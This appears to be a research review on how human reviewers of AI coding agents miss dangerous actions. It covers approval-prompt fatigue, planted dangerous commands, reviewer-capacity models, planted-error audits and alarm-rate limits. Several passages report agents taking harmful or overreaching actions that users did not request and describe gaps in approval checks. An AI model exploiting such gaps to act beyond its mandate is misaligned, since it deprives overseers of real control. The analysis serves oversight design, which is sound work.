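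Expecting an agent to be right can have the same effect, even without a habit of clicking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others said that a visible failure made them start checking again. Showing testers a dangerous command at the start of the session should make them more careful if expectation is the main cause, but a prompt that requires an unfamiliar response might help more if the main cause is habit.

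The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so by the earlier calculation they had little reason to check each prompt. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but they may have assumed that the evaluation was about their code or speed. One programmer in the coding-agent experiment said that its tasks felt low stakes and that they would have checked more on a serious task.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) tested the effect of stakes directly by having people make diagnoses with an AI's support. Those with more at stake took 0.44 standard deviations longer but trusted the AI about as much. This suggests that the Claude Code testers spent less time on each prompt than they would have on a project of their own, though taking longer doesn't guarantee that people catch more errors.

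The remaining possibility is that people read the command but couldn't judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, with little information about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs any code hidden in that script. It also examined 290 reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31, but in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

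Anthropic calls its planted commands "clearly dangerous", so lack of knowledge probably explains fewer of the misses among professional developers who read them. An experiment could test this by asking testers afterwards to sort the same commands into safe and dangerous, with no time limit. Another approach is to change the display. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's actions using one of four displays. Two of the displays contain the same facts, but one lists them chronologically and the other links them to the consequences of approving. If reviewers do better with the second, the problem was putting the facts together rather than missing information.

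### What users approve and reject in ordinary work

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so fatigue and deference don't stop them from objecting altogether. Plans may be easier to understand than commands, and they may deserve rejection more often. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have caught an error.

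An approval rate also doesn't determine a catch rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves 97% of prompts could be refusing every dangerous one or none of them. The planted command is therefore better evidence of what reviewers miss than the usage figures are, even though its setting is artificial.

The 97% also excludes decisions that users have already delegated. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. A study of how people respond to prompts doesn't count actions that ran without one, so it will understate how many dangerous actions go unreviewed.

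Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

The comparison is not randomised, and people who use manual approval may work on riskier systems or have less experience with agents. Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions but flag more harmless ones in auto mode. Seriously harmful sessions would then make up a smaller share of flagged sessions in auto mode, even though they are equally common in both modes.

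| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions that are flagged | 937 | 2,562 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The two modes are equally dangerous in this example, but the flagged sessions make manual approval look more than twice as bad. The bias could also go the other way and hide some of auto mode's advantage. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions in all their sessions, flagged or not.

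### Fewer prompts but more approvals

If people miss dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group decided whether to approve each action, and an AI model reviewed the actions for another. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

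The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group using rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer (3 to 26). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

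These figures imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for the AI reviewer. Showing fewer prompts was not enough to improve review. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt volume, since the conditions differed in several ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. People who had set rules may also have felt protected by them and checked the remaining prompts less carefully.

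In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of overreach, while the Claude Code testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had less technical knowledge, but their prompts described actions in everyday terms and they had no code to write at the same time. Seven of their 18 actions were bad, while the testers saw one bad command in a session, so the tendency to miss rare targets could explain some of the gap. The result suggests that an automated reviewer's large advantage in one setting may not carry over to another.

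### Ten seconds to decide

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied time pressure on its own. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level required for one kind of DNA test. They then looked for cases in which an expert had been right without the AI but followed it to a wrong answer. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it.

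The study detected no effect, but it could have missed a substantial one. If the assessments are treated as independent, the figures are compatible with the countdown raising or lowering the rate by about four percentage points, which is more than half of the 7% rate. When experts followed the AI into error, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and such varied errors, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

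There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when rushed. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without the countdown and 54% of the way with it (p = 0.017). If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the expert's final answer would be 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The effect is small, and in this example both answers would fall on the same side of the threshold.

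Relying more on the AI may be sensible. It reduced the experts' average error, and the countdown seemed to do less harm when the AI was available, although the study couldn't confirm that difference statistically. But when experts judged whether an image was above or below 25%, following the AI corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel rushed because of a backlog of cases rather than a countdown. They also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

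### The load of working with an AI

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining AI-assisted work with the alarm experiments. Twenty students read short Java programs, half of them with help from the chatbot Gemini, and then answered questions about the code. Every three to five seconds a motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated and they had to press a button, much as the people who looked after the simulated drones did.

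The students responded to the vibrations 11.2% more slowly on tasks where they had the AI. They were 12.7% slower while reading the code and 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when the AI was no longer available. They missed 7% of the vibrations on tasks with the AI, compared with 3% on the others, though White and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. The students may have slowed because reading the chatbot's text on a second screen gave them more to take in. Typing to the chatbot doesn't explain the slowing, because the researchers removed the periods when students were typing.

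The students' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.18). White and colleagues infer that people don't notice the extra effort of using AI. That may be right, but the students filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which they took without the AI in both conditions, so they may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading. A study of 20 people could also easily miss a modest difference in ratings.

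The experiment provides some evidence that working with an AI adds to people's load, and that people under this load are slower to notice an unrelated signal. It doesn't show that they are worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, because the students were trying to understand code and the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers. Comprehension scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with the AI and 3.23 without it, but so many students scored near the maximum that the test could have missed a real difference.

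*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI coding assistant with no assistant in an experiment where 60 people did short Python tasks. The assistants reduced workload and led to faster, more correct work. But stress and fatigue increased from task to task, and an index of how much checking people had to do partly accounted for the increase. The index counts events such as failed runs, pauses and switches between activities. Tired people may also pause more and fail more often, so a high score could be a symptom of fatigue as well as a cause.

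That experiment measured fatigue as an outcome, so it can't show whether tired reviewers miss more. The same is true of the research behind *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), a news report on workers who felt exhausted by using too many AI tools that needed their oversight. Both make it more plausible that some reviewers are under strain. None of these studies tested whether strain makes reviewers miss more, by tiring people first or giving them queues of different lengths and then counting the planted errors they caught.

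### Eyes, hearts and sweat

Several studies have recorded bodily signals while people worked with AI, but most did not ask them to find its errors.

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), students in Italy and Denmark wrote programs with and without an AI assistant. Their skin conductance was related to how well they performed when they worked without the AI but not when they used it, and it did not distinguish the two conditions. Brain activity and blinking did, in ways that Burelli and colleagues interpret as lower mental engagement when students used the AI, but each signal differed on only one of the two tasks. The skin-conductance result suggests that a sensor that works for ordinary programming may not work for people supervising an AI. This evidence is weak, because a correlation can be significant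 in one condition and not the other even when the two correlations are nearly the same.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements and skin conductance of 24 people who read pairs of AI answers and chose the one they preferred. They read the preferred answers differently from the rejected ones. But a preference has no agreed right answer, so nobody can say which choices were mistakes.

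Other eye-tracking studies are closer to reviewing but address different questions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) studied people reviewing code labelled as AI-written. According to its title, they spent more time on the code but did not examine it differently. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) studied how urgency and reputation affect trust among 37 developers, who fixed bugs with help from either a colleague or the AI assistant GitHub Copilot.

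| Study | What people did | What the researchers recorded | Did they count missed AI errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Read code with or without AI help | Responses to vibrations, NASA-TLX | No |
| Burelli and colleagues | Wrote code with or without AI help | Brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate, NASA-TLX | No |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Chose between AI answers | Eye movements, skin conductance | No |
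| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checked a coding agent's work | Eye movements, heart rate, breathing, NASA-TLX | Yes |

Only the coding-agent experiment recorded people's heart and breathing measures while they looked for planted faults. These measures did not distinguish successes from failures. They showed arousal falling gradually over the session, which suggests that the watch was mostly recording people settling in. Participants also completed the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report whether their ratings were related to the faults they missed.

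Comparing eye movements between people can give a misleading picture of when any one person will miss a fault. Across all the silent faults, gaze paused 147 times a minute when people fixed the fault and 167 times when they missed it. But among the 16 participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, gaze paused about seven times a minute more on the task where they succeeded. An alert triggered by frequent pauses would tend to go off at the wrong moments for these people. After the researchers accounted for time on task and other differences, the relationship within each person was too uncertain to rely on.

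Simpler signs better distinguished the tasks where people fixed the silent fault from those where they missed it. People spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the fault, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. The 16 participants with mixed results also rated themselves nearly one point out of five more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. But like the workload ratings in the formaldehyde plant, these ratings were collected after the task, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough.

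None of these studies recorded skin conductance while people searched for an AI's errors, so there is no evidence that it can predict a missed AI warning. Such evidence would be hard to get. Anthropic's study produced 910 misses, but only one from each person, which is too few to learn how anyone's body behaves before a miss. Researchers could plant dozens of faults for each reviewer, but reviewers would then come to expect faults and would probably catch more of them. The experiment would therefore no longer resemble ordinary work, in which nearly every prompt is harmless.

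## Setting the number of reviews by the reviewer's capacity

If reviewers miss more when they have more to check, a company could protect them by sending them less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the simplest calculation, which multiplies the number of outputs by the time each one needs and compares the result with the time reviewers have. A reviewer who has 300 minutes and needs five minutes per output can check 60. If 120 arrive, half must wait or go unchecked, or the reviewer must hurry. The calculation doesn't show how many errors a hurried reviewer would miss. To estimate that, someone has to measure or assume how the catch rate changes with load.

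### A simulated reviewer who tires after 25 reviews

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes it. In Turan's model, a software guard gives each action of a coding agent a risk score. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on n, the number of reviews so far:

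r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the person's capacity. Reliability stays at 1 until the person has done C reviews, then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. If C is 25:

| Reviews so far | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 45 | 1 − 0.02 × 20 | 60% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. At the best threshold, the guard sent 80 actions to the person, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all 125, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

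If every action goes to a person, the guard can't wrongly allow any. But the reviewer then uses much of their limited capacity on harmless actions, and many of the dangerous ones arrive when the reviewer's reliability is already low. A simplified version of the calculation, which assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, shows how the two effects compare.

| What the person reviews | Average reliability | Dangerous actions the person sees | Dangerous actions that get through |
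|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 actions | 48.5% | 100% | 52% |
| 80 actions chosen at random | 64.5% | 64% | 59% |
| 80 actions that include 85% of the dangerous ones | 64.5% | 85% | 45% |

Fewer reviews therefore help only if the guard chooses well. In this example, the 80 actions have to include more than 75% of the dangerous ones.

If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, sending every action for review would never be worse than sending fewer, because the extra reviews would come last and each would still have a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action. A radiologist with a queue of flagged scans could work this way, but a programmer overseeing an agent can't, because each approval prompt appears when the agent reaches that step.

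Turan chose the curve without fitting it to data and tested no human reviewers. The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated reviewers. Its curves include a short warm-up and a gentler decline than Turan's. In one, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%.

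Measurements from airports suggest a much gentler decline still. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Meuter and Lacherez of screeners who checked X-ray images of baggage. When screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, when they had seen more than 160 images. In Turan's model, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 100% to 20% over 40 reviews. The screeners' catch rate also held steady when they worked more slowly, whereas in the model 65 reviews lower the reviewer's catch rate by the same amount whether they take an hour or a day. Baggage screeners are trained specialists, so programmers might tire faster, but nobody has measured a curve like Turan's in people who review AI agents.

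### If a fresh reviewer already misses most dangers

Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect. The Claude Code testers, for example, caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

Suppose a reviewer's reliability starts at 17% and falls by the same proportion as that of Turan's reviewer. Every catch rate in the model then shrinks to 17% of its former value. The best threshold catches 10% of dangerous actions instead of 58%, and full review catches 7% instead of 43%. Sending the reviewer fewer actions is still better, but at least 90% of dangerous actions get through either way, so the company would gain far more from a better reviewer or an automatic block than from a better threshold. Turan's guard cannot block actions itself.

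The conclusion fails if poor reviewers have little reliability left to lose. A reviewer who catches 20% of dangerous actions from the first review to the last will catch the most by seeing everything. In general, sending fewer actions is better only when:

share of dangerous actions sent × average reliability with fewer reviews > average reliability when reviewing everything

If fatigue reduces reliability proportionally, the starting level of reliability cancels out of this comparison. The result then depends on how steeply reliability falls and how well the guard chooses.

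A weak reviewer can even be a reason to send more cases for review. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the reviewer's success rate as fixed and calculates how many cases a company must send to people to reach a target reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies it examined sent every case to a person, which amounts to not using the agent. If real reviewers are both weak and quick to tire, their weakness is a reason to send more cases but their fatigue is a reason to send fewer, and a company can't tell which to follow without measuring how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with load.

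### Estimating load from a submarine's surroundings

Turan's model measures load only by the number of reviews, but a reviewer may also have other work. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating that other work from a submarine's instruments. Its example is a fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. Under the proposal, the technician also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices, where a hidden malicious program can appear in the same list as an outdated printer.

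The proposed system would rate the technician's load as high if, for example, the submarine is in transit at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. It would rate load as low when the submarine is deep or the crew is training. An AI system would analyse the security alerts. As load rose, it would handle more of them itself and show the technician only the riskiest, sometimes as a single step for them to check.

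This approach avoids two problems with ratings and skin sensors, because the readings are available before anyone misses an alert and nobody has to wear anything. The simulated drone study also gives it some indirect support. The best forecasts of missed buzzes in that study used only the number of drones and the length of the session, which are features of the task rather than measurements of the person doing it. But Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether a submarine's readings predict how well its crew review alerts. They call this central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say the thresholds still need calibration.

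The main objection is that the system would hold back warnings when they matter most. Conklin and colleagues themselves write that a real intrusion would do the most damage in the same conditions that make the technician busiest, such as a crowded passage in shallow water.

They reply that the system would estimate load separately from exposure, which is the chance that current outside connections could let an attack in.

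| Situation | Load | Exposure | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine communications | Low | High | Show more alerts |
| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | Hold back low-value alerts |
| Busy, with outside connections open | High | High | Decide by the alert's importance and whether experts on shore can help |

High load would therefore hide only low-value alerts, and high exposure would bring more alerts to the technician however busy they were.

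This answers only part of the objection. Exposure measures how likely an attack is, not how much damage it would do. A submarine in a crowded passage with its communications off would have high load and low exposure, but an intruder who got in earlier could still do great harm. The reply also relies on the AI to recognise which alerts are low-value, but a human reviewer is supposed to catch mistakes in that judgement.

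The earlier rule for ignoring alarms makes the disagreement more precise. An alert is worth checking if the chance that it is true exceeds the burden of checking it divided by the harm of missing it. Suppose a crowded passage doubles the burden of checking, because distracting the technician then does more damage. If the harm of missing an alert stays the same, the system should show fewer alerts. If that harm triples, the system should show more, even though the technician is busier.

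Conklin and colleagues propose keeping a record of every alert the AI handled and regularly sending a sample to a person. This can limit the risk but not remove it. If a reviewer checked a random sample of 200 hidden alerts and correctly found that none was genuine, up to about 1.5% of the rest could still be genuine.

### Planted errors

A more direct approach is to measure what reviewers miss. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. One of the many measures they urge is for companies to plant known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed one might then take a break, switch to another task or get more training. They present this as a position and ran no experiment of their own.

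*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using similar tests to decide whether human approval counts as a safeguard at all. The tests would inject wrong but harmless actions and intercept them before they take effect. If a bank's logs show that people approve by reflex, the paper proposes reclassifying the agent, whatever its settings, from one that needs a person's approval for every important action to one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

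Airports have done something similar for years, using software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport, where 2.9% of bags had a planted image. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past security. Screeners whose catch rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

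This is good evidence that planted errors can reveal who catches more real ones, but the two catch rates can differ. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Some planted images are unrealistically easy, although *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in only about one image in six, with a small effect on detection.

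The airport's results also illustrate Mitchell and colleagues' warning that people may learn to do well on a measure without doing the job better. The catch rate for planted images rose over the four years, but screeners may have either improved or come to recognise the images. Companies that test AI reviewers would therefore need a steady supply of new errors.

Another difficulty is the number of tests required. The airport needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to tell better screeners from worse ones with modest reliability, and over 200 to reach the level usually recommended for decisions about individuals. If 2.9% of approval prompts contained a planted error, a programmer would have to answer about 3,450 prompts to see 100 planted errors. A team of ten would see 100 between them after 345 prompts each, but this would measure the team's catch rate, not any one member's. About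 80 planted errors at the start of a shift and 80 at the end would usually be enough to detect a fall in a team's catch rate from 80% to 60%.

Planted errors can also help distinguish overload from lack of knowledge. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what careful reviewers find when they have enough time. If a team catches 50% of planted errors under normal load and 80% with no time limit, a lighter load might recover up to 30 percentage points, but the remaining 20 would require more knowledge or a better display. The company should also record how often reviewers reject sound outputs.

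### Breaks, rotation and review times

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Airports already do both under the European limit on continuous screening, which Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) describe as a precaution without clear evidence. They had professional screeners work through a simulated hour of screening, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group's performance fell, and the breaks made no difference to it. However, the screeners who took breaks reported less distress, so a measure can reduce stress without reducing misses. A company could still have good reason to offer breaks, but it shouldn't assume they will improve the catch rate.

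In Buser and colleagues' 2023 field study, differences between airport screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as load, time on task, time of day and the date combined. Load was high for only 15% of images. At that airport, choosing or training screeners would probably have prevented more misses than limiting their load, and a single capacity for everyone, like the C in Turan's model, would have suited few screeners.

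Mitchell and colleagues would track two further signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention: reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and reviewers disagree with the agent less often. Both are easy to record but ambiguous. In the field study, screeners got faster over a session even when their catch rate held steady, much as the breast-screening experts did. Reviewers may disagree less because they have given up or because the agent has improved. A company could find out by checking whether the same reviewers also miss more planted errors.

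Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance and employers could use the data to judge staff. Measuring a whole team would reduce that risk and require fewer planted errors per person.

### Limits on alarm rates

Process plants have limited the load on operators for decades. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Investigators at the Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. Targets like EEMUA's are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, according to the automation supplier Emerson.

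Researchers at Louisiana State University later had more than 30 students, trained on a pipeline simulator, handle 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance* reports that performance was flat up to 10 alarms. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20.

This is the closest real evidence for the shape of Turan's curve, in which performance holds steady up to a limit and falls sharply beyond it. But the experiment varied how fast alarms came, while Turan's curve depends on how many reviews a person has already done. The students' limit could also have been anywhere between 10 and 20, since the experiment tested no rate in between.

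The limit also depends on the person, the alarms and how they are displayed. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that professional operators performed about the same as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. In a separate test with rates of up to 30, the professionals faced fewer top-priority alarms at the highest rate than the students had faced at ten, so the number of alarms can be a poor measure of workload. At 20 alarms, students did better when the display grouped them by category instead of listing them by time. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, prioritising alarms may also have helped operators without reducing the number of alarms.

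AI companies can copy the method of increasing the rate in steps to find where performance drops, but their reviewers can't simply adopt a limit of one warning a minute. In the coding-agent experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault. A programmer given one such task a minute would have less than a tenth of that time.

### Which measures need a theory of stress

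In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent proposes 40 actions an hour, and any action nobody reviews goes ahead. A company picks actions to review at random, plants errors among them and measures the catch rate at three review speeds.

| Reviews per hour | Measured catch rate | Share of all dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 15% |
| 20 | 55% | 27.5% |
| 40 | 25% | 25% |

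The company should choose 20 reviews an hour. It doesn't need to know whether reviewers at the highest speed were stressed, tired, bored or short of time. The same is true of most of the other proposals.

| Measure | What the company needs to know | Does it need a theory of stress? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting reviews per hour | Catch rates at several speeds | No |
| Scheduling breaks or rotation | Catch rates with and without them | No |
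| Adding a second reviewer | How often both miss the same error | No |
| Acting on fast reviews or rare disagreement | Whether these go with missed errors | No |
| Holding back alerts according to the surroundings | Whether the surroundings predict misses, and how much harm a hidden alert could do | No, but it needs a tested link between load and misses |
| Calling a break when a sensor detects stress | Whether the sensor detects stress, and whether that stress leads to misses | Yes |

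A company also has to decide what happens when the limit is reached. Reid and colleagues would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes either restricting what the agent may do or adding a second approver when there are too many requests. Two reviewers who each catch half of the dangerous actions will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they both miss the same actions. The company could test which figure is closer to the truth by planting errors.

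Measured catch rates are a poor guide to conditions that nobody has tested. A company that has measured its reviewers at up to 40 actions an hour can't tell from those results how many errors they would catch at 100 during an emergency, or after a new agent starts making subtler mistakes. It would need either a new test or a theory of why people miss errors. If it used a theory in which stress causes the misses, when the real cause was lack of knowledge, it would get the wrong answer.
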